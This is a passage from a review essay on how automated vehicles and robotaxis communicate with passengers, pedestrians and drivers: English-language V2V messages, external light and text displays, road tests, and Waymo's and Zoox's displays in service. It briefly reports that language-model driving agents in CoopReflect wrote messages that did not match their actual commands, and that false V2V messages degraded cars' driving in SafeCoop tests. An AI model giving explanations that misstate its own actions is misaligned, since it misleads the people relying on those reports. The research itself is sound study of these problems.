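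Field evidence is scarce as well. *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving* (Hu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed about 400 publications on cooperation between vehicles and found that most testing took place in simulators, on prepared datasets or offline.

People would struggle to keep up with the amount of text. In the left-turn scenario, a fast version of the *CoopReflect* system wrote messages averaging 298 bytes, or about 50 words. At four words a second, a person would need about 12 seconds to read one, and a vehicle that sent a message every half second would send about 25 more in that time. A LangCoop message of 1.8 KB would take more than a minute to read. The paper on *CoopReflect* acknowledges that messages for people would need to be shorter.

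Directions are another difficulty. In one example from the paper, a truck reports a car "to my left", which may be the recipient's right. *SafeCoop* includes software that rewrites such descriptions from the receiving vehicle's point of view, and a human driver would need the same help.

A readable message may also fail to reflect why the car acted as it did. The models in *CoopReflect* wrote the message along with the driving command, and after one type of individual training the two did not always match. Untrained models sometimes received warnings that made sense to the researchers and then failed to respond appropriately. Someone reading the messages could have seen a sensible exchange followed by a crash. In-vehicle explanations have the same faithfulness problem.

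The original models took about ten seconds of real time for each half-second decision. To get this below half a second, the researchers trained a small model to copy the larger models' commands and messages without writing out any reasoning. The small model's messages are still in English, but people can no longer check them against written reasoning.

A direct test would check whether people who read the messages predict each vehicle's next move better than people who see only how the vehicles move. It would include cases where a vehicle's action doesn't match its message.

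### When a message is false

With V2V messages, a passenger has to trust a vehicle that she isn't in and may not be able to see. Its report could be wrong because of a faulty sensor, a software error or a dishonest sender. In simulations for *SafeCoop*, cars had an average driving score of 55.9 with genuine messages and 34.7 with none. When some messages had false content, the score fell to 30.3, slightly below the score with no messages. Software that checked messages before the cars used them raised the score to 51.3.

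These checks include comparing each message with what the receiving car can see and with messages from other vehicles. But a warning is most useful when the receiving car can't see the hazard, and so can't confirm the warning with its own cameras. On a quiet road, there may also be no other vehicles whose messages could confirm it. A person reading the message would have the same problem, and good English wouldn't help her decide whether to believe it.

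### A truck that tells pedestrians about traffic

A few experiments have shown people information about traffic they could not see or might overlook, but on displays rather than as V2V text. *Evaluating Highly Automated Trucks as Signaling Lights* (Colley, Mytilineos and colleagues, 2020) studied a situation much like the one with the broken-down truck in *CoopReflect*, but with a pedestrian waiting to get past. The truck reported what its own sensors were assumed to detect, so no radio link was involved.

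In virtual reality, 20 people had to get past a driverless truck that had backed into a construction site and was blocking the pavement. To walk around the front, they had to step into the road, where the truck made it hard to see oncoming traffic. Three versions of the truck indicated whether the road was clear, one by saying "free" or "busy", one by showing those words, and one by showing a green arrow or a red cross. A fourth projected a zebra crossing when the road was clear. A fifth lit up the part of the truck nearest the pedestrian to show that it had detected them, with colours suggesting where it was safer to walk.

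On a seven-point scale, people rated the truck's trustworthiness at 3.30 on average without a display, 5.30 with the arrow and 5.34 with text. Their average rating of how easy its communication was to understand rose from 2.34 without a display to 6.05 with the arrow. On a longer trust questionnaire, every version that reported on the traffic scored significantly higher than no display, but the version that showed only detection did not. This is some evidence that the content of the message raised trust, not just the presence of a display.

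When the road was clear, people took an average of 22.9 seconds to pass the truck without a display and 11.5 seconds with the arrow. Practice probably accounts for part of the difference, because everyone did the trials without a display first. The researchers also explained each display beforehand, and the displays were always right.

Participants also showed signs of overtrust. They walked behind the truck instead of in front of it in 6 of the 40 trials without a display, but in only 3 of the 200 with one. One participant suggested that it might be better to direct people behind the truck, yet still walked in front. Another felt tempted to look only at the projected crossing and not at the traffic. Colley and colleagues don't claim that the route behind the truck was safer, so walking in front was not necessarily a mistake.

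"Free" is also a prediction that the road will stay clear long enough for someone to get past. The researchers assumed that the truck could detect cars up to 300 metres away, a distance a car at 50 km/h covers in about 22 seconds. If a car came into range just after someone set off, most people would have time to get past, but a slow walker might not.

The researchers suggest showing only warnings, with a sign such as "Caution" when the truck detects no traffic. They also suggest showing live video of the road on the truck itself. The pedestrian would have to trust the camera but could judge the traffic herself, which seems the better basis for accurate trust.

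### Displays that depend on other vehicles

*Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, the virtual reality test of linked displays, had 32 people cross a road with one lane in each direction. In every trial, a driverless car in the near lane stopped for them. With ordinary displays, the car projected a green zebra crossing even if traffic in the far lane was still moving. With linked displays, the crossing was red until the far lane was safe, and a Wi-Fi symbol showed that the cars were communicating.

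Compared with no display, ordinary displays raised trust by 0.52 points, a significant increase. Linked displays gave people more information about the street, but their 0.38-point increase in trust was not significant. Both kinds made people feel safer.

There were 7 collisions without a display, 10 with ordinary displays and 12 with linked ones, all in the far lane. These differences could easily be due to chance, and they do not suggest that the displays made people any safer. Participants attributed almost half of the collisions to misjudging distance or time, which was partly a limitation of the simulation.

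The design of the linked display may have reduced people's trust in it. Its red zebra crossing confused even some of those who had read about it beforehand, because a zebra crossing means that people can cross, while red means that they shouldn't. Among those who hadn't read about it, many didn't know what the Wi-Fi symbol meant, and five took its spreading waves as an invitation to cross.

Some people who knew that the cars were connected also thought that once one car had stopped for a pedestrian, the other should stop too, and they doubted the connection when it didn't. But a car may be too close to stop safely even when it has received a message that another car has stopped. Telling people that cars exchange messages could therefore lead them to expect cooperation that the cars can't always provide.

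All three collisions caused by people misreading a display involved the ordinary, unlinked ones. Two participants thought the green crossing covered the whole street. The third had read about linked displays and assumed these were linked. People would be prone to the same mistake in a city with both kinds of display.

In one scenario, the linked display stayed red throughout, as it might with a weak connection, even when there were safe gaps in the far lane. At least three-quarters of the participants crossed anyway, judging by the few trials in which people did not cross. They were right that there were safe gaps, but some chose unsafe ones, and six collisions happened in these trials.

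### Warnings to drivers

Drivers face a similar choice when the dashboard warns them about a hazard that another vehicle has reported. *Cooperative warning systems* (Naujoks, Kiesel and Neukum, 2016) reports a simulator study of 80 drivers, some of whom had a warning system that was always right and others one that was right 60% of the time. The unreliable system gave some drivers false alarms with no obvious reason and others unnecessary alarms with a plausible reason, such as a pedestrian near the road who then stayed on the pavement.

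False alarms that combined sound with a visual warning made drivers less likely to comply with later warnings, but unnecessary alarms did not. Drivers seem to tolerate a warning that turns out not to matter if they can see what prompted it. In a simulator, drivers' trust in ordinary collision warnings followed the same pattern.

V2V warnings are especially prone to this problem because they often concern something out of sight. Suppose a car reports a broken-down van around a bend, but the van is gone by the time the next driver arrives. The warning was true when the car sent it, but the driver sees an empty road and may conclude that it was false. Even a system that made no mistakes could lose drivers' trust this way.

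A message in ordinary language might help by giving the reason for a warning, such as "A van had broken down here but has now moved." That could make an apparently false alarm seem merely unnecessary. It would also make a faulty system's errors easy to explain away, because the driver couldn't check whether there had ever been a van.

### Machines that communicate silently

People might also feel uneasy about machines exchanging information without them. *Would You Rely on an Eerie Agent?* (2025), a review of research on eeriness and trust, describes a 2014 laboratory experiment by Williams et al. in which people worked with two robots on a simulated disaster relief task. The robots either spoke to each other aloud or communicated silently. Participants seem to have found the silent robots slightly creepier, but the experiment suggested that robots may be able to communicate silently without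 losing their human teammates' trust.

This is only indirect evidence about cars, because the participants were working with the robots and had reason to want to know what the robots told each other, whereas nobody expects to overhear two cars. If the result applies to traffic, letting people listen in is unlikely to raise trust much by itself. Readable V2V messages would have to give people information they could use, such as whether a car they can't see is coming.

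## Tests with real cars, and the case that motion says enough

Most of the experiments on external displays described so far used virtual or filmed cars. A real car can injure someone who misjudges it, and pedestrians have to notice its display amid sunlight, reflections and everything else in the street. Tests with real cars are therefore a better guide to whether pedestrians would use a display.

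### Hiding the driver

Most researchers don't have a driverless car to experiment with, so they usually hide the driver of an ordinary one. For *Ghost driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2015) fitted a car with laser sensors, cameras and stickers, and hid its driver in a costume that looked like a car seat. In their first field studies, more than 80% of participants believed the car was driving itself. According to IBTimes UK, Ford and Virginia Tech used the same disguise in a van that drove around Arlington, Virginia, in August 2017, until a television journalist discovered the man in the seat.

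A hidden driver can brake if something goes wrong, which makes it more acceptable to let people step out in front of the car. But unlike the simulator experiment in Leeds, none of the road tests described here deliberately included a car that signaled it would yield and then drove on. The road tests can therefore show whether a true signal affects when people cross, but not how many people would follow a false one.

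### Light and braking on a test track

Lau, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *From Visions to Reality*, had 43 people cross in front of a Mercedes van on a closed track in Braunschweig, Germany. The van approached at 30 km/h and braked gently from 27.5 metres away or harder from 20 metres. A cyan light band under its windscreen stayed off, shone steadily to show that the van was driving itself, or began to pulse when the van was 27.5 metres away to show that it would yield. When the van braked from 20 metres, the pulse began about 0.9 seconds before the braking.

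Participants wore ear muffs because the sound of an electric vehicle slowing down could have revealed what it was about to do. In two of the eight trials, the van drove past with its light off. For ethical reasons, the researchers had told participants that such trials would occur, and nobody stepped out during them.

People started to cross about a second sooner with the pulsing light than without a light. Lau and colleagues also report that people crossed sooner when the van braked late, which was the opposite of what they had expected. But they started timing when the braking began, and the late braking began 0.9 seconds further into the approach. Their figures also allow a comparison from the same point on the road, along with the van's approximate speed when the average participant set off:

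| Light and braking | Seconds after braking began | Seconds after the 27.5 m mark | Van's speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No light, early braking | 3.06 | 3.06 | 11 km/h |
| No light, late braking | 1.94 | 2.84 | 11 km/h |
| Pulsing light, early braking | 1.96 | 1.96 | 18 km/h |
| Pulsing light, late braking | 1.08 | 1.98 | 19 km/h |

However the van braked, people started crossing when it had slowed to about 11 km/h if it had no light, and about two seconds after the pulse began if it had the pulsing light. This suggests that the light largely replaced the van's motion as the cue for when to go. Participants had good reason to use the light, since the researchers had explained it and asked them to cross as soon as they recognised that the van was going to yield.

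Seven of the 43 started to cross before the van had begun to brake. The light was accurate, so they were not harmed, but they would presumably have done the same if it had been false. That share is less than half the share who were on the road at the first false signal in Leeds, but people in Braunschweig had less than a second to make this mistake, compared with nearly three in Leeds.

Average trust was 5.53 out of 7 with the pulsing light and about 5.07 without a light. According to the abstract, people found the pulsing light more trustworthy than no light, but the difference was not statistically significant. Braking affected trust, though it had little effect on when people set off. With the pulsing light, people trusted the van more when it braked early (5.84) than when it braked late (5.23).

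The steady light did worse than the pulsing one, with average trust of 4.74. People also rated the van's behaviour as less safe with the steady light than with no light. Lau and colleagues suggest that participants were waiting for the light to pulse. A light that only marks a car as automated could therefore make people uneasy if they have learned to expect a signal that the car will yield.

### A car that really drove itself

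In *Pedestrian and Passenger Interaction with Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), Izquierdo, Alonso and colleagues used a car that actually drove itself along a road on a Spanish university campus, with a backup driver only for emergencies. The 32 participants took turns as pedestrian and front-seat passenger while the car stopped at a crosswalk, braking gently from 40 metres or harder from 20 metres.

In half of these trials, a strip on the bumper was red while the car was cruising and turned green when it began to brake. At the same moment, a screen inside announced "pedestrian detected" and showed the pedestrian on video. These averages, on a scale from 1 to 7, come from the counts of answers in the paper:

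| Braking | Displays | Pedestrians' confidence that the car would yield | Passengers' confidence in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle | Off | 5.25 | 5.94 |
| Gentle | On | 6.16 | 6.16 |
| Harder | Off | 4.69 | 5.00 |
| Harder | On | 5.31 | 5.53 |

The external display made pedestrians significantly more confident with both kinds of braking, but they entered the road earlier only when the car braked gently. Izquierdo and colleagues conclude that when the car braked harder, the risk people saw in its motion mattered more than the display. The display's timing may also have contributed, because with harder braking the strip stayed red until the car was 20 metres away, so people saw the green light later. Judged by a questionnaire alone, the display would have seemed to help equally with both kinds of braking.

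The screen significantly raised passengers' confidence only when the car braked harder. When it braked gently, they could probably feel early on that it was stopping. Gentle braking also raised their confidence more than the screen did.

The "harder" braking was 1.73 m/s², the same rate that Lau and colleagues used for their gentle braking. The two studies therefore can't establish how hard a car has to brake before people stop acting on its display.

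### A campus road and a parking garage

For *Go Ahead, Please!*, Loew and colleagues (2022) sent 30 people on a walk around university grounds in Munich, telling them it was a test of GPS tracking. A BMW with its driver hidden under a seat cover approached them at 20 km/h. On average, people started to cross 1.41 seconds after the car began to brake when it had a pulsing light band, and 2.30 seconds after when it had none.

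The stated speed and distances imply that the car took about 1.1 seconds to stop. If those figures are accurate, the average participant set off after the car had stopped, even with the light on, and the light mainly shortened their hesitation after the stop. Wilbrink and Oehl's light band had a similar effect in virtual reality. The car in Munich also stopped in all 12 of each participant's encounters, so people could have learned to expect this without looking at the light. Twenty-one participants said they had always known what the car would do next. When explaining why, they mentioned its braking 16 times and its displays 11 times.

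In *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians* (2018), Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues used a right-hand-drive Volvo with a dummy steering wheel on the left. The real driver sat on the right, while the person behind the dummy wheel either looked at pedestrians or read a newspaper. In a parking garage, 24 people rated how safe they felt as the car approached at about 12 km/h. The median rating was 5 out of 5 when the person behind the dummy wheel was paying attention, 3 when she was reading, and 5 when she was reading but a light on the windscreen signalled that the car would yield.

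The light therefore made up for the loss of an attentive driver. But a driver reading a newspaper may be more alarming than an empty seat, so the light might make less difference in a car with nobody at the wheel. Participants also needed training to understand the light. In a smaller test by the same researchers, eight of nine people noticed it before anyone had explained it, but they could not work out what it was for.

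### Displays in city traffic

The effects were weaker in ordinary traffic. *Understanding the Headless Rider* (Forke, Fröhlich and colleagues, 2021) describes a test in August 2020 in which 30 people crossed streets in Vienna near an automated shuttle bus that was running a public service. A screen behind the windscreen showed an icon of the road user the bus had detected. For half the participants, the screen also showed "bus brakes" or "bus starts".

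The questionnaires showed that the display had no significant effect on how safe participants felt or how predictable the shuttle seemed. Participants answered the trust questions only after the walk with the display, so their answers can't show whether it raised trust. In interviews, 14 people said the display made them feel safer, 14 said it made no difference and two said it made them feel less safe. Those two had seen a message or icon that did not seem to match what the shuttle was doing. Many of those who noticed no difference already felt safe because the shuttle was slow.

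The design may explain much of this result. The software showed "bus brakes" when a sensor detected that the shuttle was decelerating, so the message appeared only after braking had started and gave people no advance notice. Many participants also found the display hard to understand. The paper states that 17 people understood it and 12 did not, but its breakdowns by gender, age and type of display all imply the reverse.

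Pedestrians may not notice a display on a busy street. *External human–machine interfaces* (de Winter and Dodou, 2022) describes a 2019 study in real traffic by Cefkin and colleagues, in which pedestrians often missed a light strip on the car. In a 2018 hidden-driver study by Shutko and colleagues, people did not look at the car more often when it had a display.

Researchers at the University of Nottingham later tested a display that was harder to miss, driving a car with a hidden driver around a campus for several days. The front of the car showed designs such as a face or expressive eyes, with short messages such as "I am giving way" (Road Safety GB, *‘Ghost driver’ study uses visual displays to communicate with pedestrians*). In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) found that human-like designs got the best ratings for trust and clarity, and an abstract design the worst.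 The most human-like design also attracted more and longer glances, which could be a drawback if people spend less time watching other traffic. Many pedestrians said they still relied on the car's motion, although they wanted future cars to have explicit messages too.

### What people do in ordinary traffic

Designers often justify external displays as a replacement for drivers' eye contact and gestures. This argument is weaker if people seldom use those signals. In a 2021 study of ordinary traffic, Lee, Madigan and others found that road users rarely used explicit communication when deciding who should go first. As de Winter and Dodou point out, pedestrians often can't see a driver's eyes anyway, because of darkness, sunglasses or glare on the windscreen.

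Pedestrians also seem to manage without a visible driver. In a second *Ghost Driver* paper, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) studied 67 people who met their disguised car at a crosswalk or traffic circle. According to Habibovic and colleagues, people generally behaved as they would around any other car unless it drove recklessly, such as by braking late. De Winter and Dodou report a similar result from a 2019 study by Moore and colleagues, in which most pedestrians crossed without noticing anything unusual and hardly changed how they walked.

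However, *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020) found that pedestrians in the Netherlands did change their behaviour around a hidden-driver car. Groups looked at the hidden-driver car for longer than people on their own did, but at a normal car for less time. This and the earlier finding can both be right, since someone can look longer at a strange car and then cross as usual.

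Other studies suggest that eye contact matters more than the traffic observations imply. Habibovic and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Sucha and colleagues in which 84% of pedestrians sought eye contact with drivers. In 2020, Uttley and colleagues observed a car park where pedestrians looked at the driver in 65% of encounters. But pedestrians may look at a driver without exchanging signals, for example to see whether the driver is on the phone. So gestures can be rare even if pedestrians often get useful information from seeing the driver.

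In a 2022 online experiment by Onkhar and colleagues, eye contact from the driver made people more willing to cross when the car was slowing down or waiting. It had no effect while the car was far away, and did not persuade people to cross in front of a car that was driving off. A display that replaces the driver's eye contact is also likely to be most useful when the car is slowing down or waiting.

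### The dispute over external displays

De Winter and Dodou reviewed the arguments for and against displays without endorsing either side. The case against displays starts from evidence that pedestrians mainly watch how cars move. If they rarely need anything from the driver, a driverless car doesn't need a display to replace one, and adding it only puts another light on a crowded street. By mid-2019, researchers had proposed 70 different designs without agreeing on colours or wording.

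A display may also reach the wrong person when several people are waiting, and several cars may show signals at once. De Winter and Dodou wrote in 2022 that researchers did not seem to have considered two or more automated cars signalling to the same pedestrian. In later simulator experiments, true signals from cars in one lane led some people to overlook cars in the other, which strengthens this objection.

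The best argument for displays is that they can provide information before the car's motion does. De Winter and Dodou illustrate this with a 2019 virtual reality experiment by De Clercq and colleagues, in which cars began to brake 35 metres from the pedestrian. The display helped most when it changed at 50 metres, before the car braked. Human drivers have no standard signal for "I am about to slow down", so a display could improve on today's traffic. Evidence that drivers rarely gesture does not count against this argument.

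But pedestrians can't check a signal that comes before the vehicle brakes. The seven people in Braunschweig who set off before the van slowed got the full benefit of the early signal, but would have had no protection if it had been wrong. Whether the benefit is worth the risk depends on how often such signals are false or meant for someone else, which the road tests did not measure.

Supporters of displays also point out that motion can mislead. In a 2012 analysis of 56 European crashes at intersections, 36 of the pedestrians and cyclists had seen the vehicle but misjudged the situation, for example by assuming that the driver had seen them. A display might have helped some of them. De Winter and Dodou acknowledge that another solution would be a car that reliably detects people and slows down, which would not require anyone to understand a light.

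People say they want displays. In De Clercq and colleagues' experiment, 23 of 28 participants ranked the car without one last. In Vienna, 17 of 30 called external communication necessary and another eight called it helpful. These answers are good evidence that displays reassure people, but they don't show as clearly that people need them. Most of the pedestrians Cefkin and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of a display, even though they had not noticed the one on the car.

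Road tests published since the review have given both sides some support. Lau and colleagues found that a light can get people to cross sooner in real crossings, and Izquierdo and colleagues found that it may not when the car brakes late. The evidence supports using displays to save time and reassure people at low speeds, but not the claim that driverless cars need them to be safe.

### Where road and simulator results differ

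Road and simulator tests agree best on timing. A pulsing light that people understood made them start crossing about a second sooner in road tests in Braunschweig and Munich, and in Wilbrink and Oehl's virtual street. But in a 2020 road test by Faas, Mathis and Baumann, which Lau and colleagues describe, people reported more trust and felt safer with a display, yet did not start crossing significantly sooner.

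The results for trust and perceived safety vary more. Colley and colleagues' light band clearly raised both in virtual reality. In Braunschweig, the pulsing light made people feel significantly safer than no light but did not significantly raise their trust. The questionnaires in Vienna showed no significant effect on perceived safety. One possible reason is that people on a real street have other evidence, such as how slowly a shuttle is moving. Another is that researchers on test tracks usually explain the display and make sure participants can see it, while people in city traffic may get no explanation and may not see it. It is therefore hard to tell how much of the difference comes from using a real car.

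### Motion designed to communicate

If pedestrians mostly watch a car's motion, engineers could make that motion easier to read, most simply by having the car brake earlier than necessary. Pedestrians in a 2017 study by Risto and colleagues felt safer when a car slowed early and continuously. But gentle braking is harder to notice. In a 2020 virtual reality study by Fuest and colleagues, people preferred a car that began braking 25 metres away to one that began at 16 metres, but took longer to recognise that it was going to yield. This may be why the display in Izquierdo and colleagues' test led people to cross sooner only when the car braked gently, since they would have been less sure then that it was yielding.

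Engineers have also tried movements that serve mainly as signals, such as tilting the car forward or steering slightly to one side. De Winter and Dodou describe a 2021 study by Sripada and colleagues, who showed 1,104 people animations of a car that moved sideways in its lane before stopping. People were slightly more likely to expect it to stop when it moved towards them, but few understood that the movement was a signal. Many thought the car was avoiding them, or that the driver or a faulty system had made a mistake.

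Even familiar movements can be confusing. A human driver may creep forward to show she wants to go first, but people who see a driverless car do this may wonder whether it has made an error. De Winter and Dodou conclude that designed movements may need standards and training, just as displays do.

Early braking, unlike these other movements, makes the car safer as well as easier to read. A car that has slowed from 30 to 15 km/h needs about a quarter of the distance to stop, whether or not a pedestrian understands why it slowed. A sideways movement or a tilt does not shorten the stopping distance, so a pedestrian who trusts it is relying on a convention, as she would with a light. Early braking can still mislead her if the car is slowing to turn a corner, and Habibovic and colleagues think a display of the car's intention would help in that case.

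## Robotaxis in service, what they display and how people respond

Robotaxis now send messages to far more people than have taken part in experiments. Waymo, the largest US operator, was providing more than 450,000 driverless trips a week by January 2026, according to its *Advice Letter 0004* (2026). Waymo sent the letter to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses passenger services, and included a safety plan describing most of the messages its cars give.

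### What Waymo's cars tell people outside

The cars' main external display is on the roof, around the sensors. At a pickup, it shows the passenger's initials so they can find their car. An icon on the back shows drivers behind that the car has stopped for someone to board, and another on all four sides warns that someone is getting out.

The roof also has an icon for yielding to pedestrians, which is the closest thing in service to the lights in the experiments. When Waymo introduced it in 2023, it consisted of moving grey and white rectangles, according to TechSpot's *Waymo driverless cars will introduce new visual cues to state their intentions*. A separate yellow pedestrian symbol meant that someone was crossing. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0003* (2025) lists a yielding icon on the back of the roof unit as a new feature. This icon is visible to drivers behind, who might otherwise overtake a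 stopped car without realising that somebody is walking in front of it.

Judging by the comprehension tests, few newcomers would know what moving rectangles mean, and some might read the pedestrian symbol as "walk".

Waymo's cars can also play spoken messages to people outside. The 2026 plan includes a request for drivers blocking a car to back up, which begins "I'm planning to move but need more space." Another message is for people stuck near a car: "I can't move at the moment but help is on the way." It doesn't include the reason the car can't move or how long help will take. Waymo's staff can choose and play these messages remotely, and the cars can play some automatically.

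### What passengers see and hear

The passenger screen shows the destination and arrival time, with buttons for calling support or asking the car to pull over. It also shows a live drawing of the road. In an undated account, Google Design says the drawing shows the car's planned path as a green line, other vehicles as simple shapes, and pedestrians and cyclists as figures made from the car's laser measurements. Riders liked seeing the figures' arms and legs move.

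This drawing is probably the message that best helps passengers judge how much to trust the car, because they can compare it with the view from the window. If a man is standing at the kerb and the screen doesn't show him, they learn that the car may not have detected him. But the drawing doesn't show why the car has slowed down.

Passengers can turn on a setting called Assistive Audio to hear the reasons for the car's actions, such as why it is yielding. Waymo offers it mainly for people with vision disabilities, so most sighted passengers probably never hear it. The car warns all passengers, on screen and by sound, if they open a door when a cyclist or other road user is approaching. Waymo (2023) describes several tests of the door warnings with employees and early customers.

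Waymo's newest vehicle, the Ojai, has three large screens, braille and support for screen readers, according to Waymo's *Same Driver, new vehicle* (2026). In July 2026, the company added a Calm Mode that dims the screen and shows very little about the trip. It also added a voice assistant based on Google's Gemini model. Waymo's *Say hi to new Ojai in-car experience* (2026) explains that the assistant can adjust the cabin, answer general questions and request a stop, but has no access to real-time driving data.

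A passenger who asks this assistant why the car just braked therefore can't get an answer based on what happened. That reduces the risk of convincing but false explanations, provided the assistant says it can't explain the braking. The assistant could still make people trust the car more, as the talking assistant in Antrobus and colleagues' simulator did.

### Zoox, Tesla and the Chinese operators

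The robotaxi from Zoox, which Amazon owns, looks the same from both ends, so people can't tell from its shape which way it will go. Its reflectors change colour to mark the front and rear, according to Autonomous Vehicle International. In June 2026, Zoox moved the reflectors to make them easier to see and added a speaker and microphone by the door, The Next Web (2026) reports. People outside can use these to talk to Zoox staff. Another 2026 feature, Find My Zoox, uses lights and sounds to show riders which vehicle is theirs, according to Engadget.

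Zoox has an unusual idea, which is to aim sound at particular people. Axios' *Seeking a common language for self-driving cars* (2021) describes a vehicle with 32 speakers for this purpose. Slides published by DVN (2023), a news service for the vehicle lighting industry, show the vehicle merging into a bike lane while signalling that it will yield. A sound that only one cyclist can hear might keep other people from thinking the signal is for them, but it would have to reach the right cyclist. There appears to be no published test of this on a street.

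Tesla's robotaxis display much less to people outside. When Tesla began carrying passengers in Austin in June 2025, it used Model Y cars with "Robotaxi" written on the side and no special display for pedestrians. Screens inside showed the route and a drawing of the traffic. In 2025, Baidu's Apollo Go, one of the largest Chinese services, also had passenger screens with a live drawing of the surroundings.

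These messages do quite different jobs:

| Message | Who receives it | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's yielding icon | Pedestrians and drivers behind | Intention |
| Waymo's request for more space | Drivers blocking the car | Intention and a request |
| Waymo's boarding and exit icons | People near a stopped car | The reason for the stop |
| Waymo's Assistive Audio | Passengers who switch it on | Reasons for actions such as yielding |
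| Drawing of the road | Passengers | What the car has detected and its planned path |
| Zoox's coloured reflectors | People nearby | Which end is the front |
| Waymo's "help is on the way" | People near a stuck car | Current state and reassurance |
| Waymo's greeting by name | Passengers | Reassurance that they are in the right car |

Few of them give a reason for how the car is driving, although many of the simulator studies of passengers tested exactly that.

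### How people respond on the street

No published study appears to have measured how many bystanders notice or understand these displays on robotaxis in service. A laboratory study with 30 people, funded by the US transport department, tested six possible displays, including a light bar, the word "yielding" and a beacon that marked a car as automated (USDOT, 2022). But these were prototypes added to videos. Waymo's cars carry cameras, so the company could probably check whether pedestrians start crossing sooner when the yielding icon is on.

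Researchers know more about how people respond to the cars' movements. In a 2023 study, Brown and colleagues analysed videos that people had posted online of Waymo cars and of Teslas using driver assistance software. The cars sometimes failed to give way, or failed to go when another driver gave way to them. The researchers called this "the halting problem". *Walking with Robots* (2026), a video study of robots in places such as stations, notes that others have since found the same problem in robots.

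Suppose a driver at a junction slows down to let a robotaxi go first, but the robotaxi doesn't move. She can't tell whether it is waiting for her, has detected something else or has broken down. If she then starts to go, it may start too. Waymo's plan describes an icon for yielding to pedestrians but none for yielding to other drivers, so she can judge only by the car's motion. The videos are good evidence that such misunderstandings happen, but they don't show how often, because people are more likely to post a strange encounter than a smooth one.

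Police have had trouble interpreting the cars' movements too. In April 2022, San Francisco police stopped a driverless car run by Cruise, a company that has since closed its robotaxi service. The car pulled away while an officer was beside it and stopped again further down the street. Cruise said the car had moved to a safer place, though it looked like it was trying to escape. *When Stopping Fails* (2026), a paper on robotaxis that block people's way by stopping, cites this incident and two Waymo cars that stalled near street closures for the city's Pride parade in 2023.

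Operators have mostly responded by giving the emergency services training and a way to reach a human. A Waymo car can ask officers to come to the front window and speak to an employee, and a code on the window connects them to a hotline. Staff can then let an officer drive the car. By January 2026, the company had trained over 11,500 first responders in California. Waymo's page for emergency crews says the company has trained more than 35,000 people from over 150 agencies in total. The GHSA, an association of state road safety offices, has also produced an online course with Waymo.

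The most important message for a firefighter may be that the car won't move. A police guide from Zoox (2025) explains how to check this in its test cars, which are converted Toyotas. After an officer presses a red button to switch off the automation, the dashboard shows an "M" for manual mode. The signal is useful, but only to people who have read the guide.

### The San Francisco power outage

In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and Waymo cars stopped and blocked roads. Waymo later explained that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. With so many lights out at once, the requests piled up and cars waited at junctions for answers.

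A driver stuck behind one of these cars could not see whether it had paused for five seconds or broken down. The spoken messages might have helped, but they depend partly on remote staff, who are likely to be busiest when many cars are stuck. The message "Help is on the way" would also have been little use to a driver deciding whether to wait or turn around.

Waymo said it would improve its emergency procedures and give its cars information about power cuts, so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. In May 2026, the CPUC asked for more detail about keeping riders safe during disruptions. The CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) summarises the reply, which covered response teams, changes to operations and communication with riders. The summary doesn't mention any new way for a stopped car to tell people around it what it is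 doing. Making the cars less likely to stop is probably the better solution, but some will still stop.

In a filing about the outage, Waymo said that some of the stopped cars had resumed driving on their own and that people had to retrieve the rest. It argued that the number of stoppages did not measure its effect on traffic, since some cars were only queuing or parked out of the way. It also reasonably declined to speculate about how first responders had experienced its cars, so someone would have to ask them.

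San Diego's public transport agency cited the outage when it objected to Waymo's expansion, fearing that stopped cars could block its trolley tracks. The CPUC ruled such objections outside the scope of its review and approved the plan in August 2026. The approval therefore means that the plan met the commission's passenger safety requirements, but it does not show that Waymo's messages work.

### What riders and residents trust

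Deng and He (2026) interviewed 18 people and took robotaxi rides themselves for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*. Some users felt anxious about having less control. Others considered robotaxis safer than human drivers because the cars were cautious and obeyed the law. Users also liked the consistent driving, but complained that the cars were not transparent enough and worried about what would happen in an emergency.

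In Lee and See's terms, much of this trust is based on performance. People who have watched a car drive carefully can trust it while finding its explanations inadequate, which suggests that messages are not the main source of riders' trust. However, 18 interviews can't establish how common this is, especially since people frightened of robotaxis are less likely to ride in them. For the same reason, higher trust among riders than non-riders wouldn't prove that riding increases trust.

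Passengers who worry about emergencies learn almost nothing from a smooth ride about what the car would do in a crash or a power cut. A message could give them that information. Waymo plays a safety video at the start of a passenger's first trip, and its support staff typically answer calls within a minute.

Trust is much lower among the general public. In early 2025, the motoring organisation AAA found that 13% of US drivers would trust a self-driving vehicle enough to ride in one, up from 9% a year earlier. Most of these drivers lived in places without robotaxis, so riding in the cars or seeing their displays can't explain much of the change. News and conversations with friends are more likely explanations. For people who live near the cars, a survey that asks only about overall trust can't separate the effect of the roof icons from the effect of seeing the cars drive every day.

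### Blind and low-vision passengers

Passengers who can't see the road or the screen depend more on the car's messages. For *Designing for Dignity while Driving* (2025), Ma, Gomez and colleagues took 16 blind and low-vision people for a ride in a people carrier, in groups of up to three. An experienced driver stood in for the automation and did not talk to them. Afterwards, the participants handled objects that represented different kinds of touch feedback, such as a vibrating box and a heat pad.

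The participants began with considerable "faith" in driverless cars, but wanted several layers of information during the ride to build trust. They preferred voice to touch, and earlier studies cited in the paper also give little support for touch. In one by Fink and colleagues, adding touch feedback to a voice system did not significantly improve navigation. In another by Ranjbar and colleagues, people found memorising vibration patterns hard work.

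The participants' initial faith may not be typical. Before the ride, the researchers played them a Waymo promotional video in which the head of a blindness organisation explains why she uses the service. Participants had also volunteered for a study of driverless cars, and many relied on partners or support workers for transport. Someone with few other ways to travel alone has a strong reason to hope that the cars are safe. A survey of 211 blind and low-vision people by Bennett and colleagues, cited in the paper, found that hopes of independence made people willing to use driverless cars, but they worried about safety and cost.

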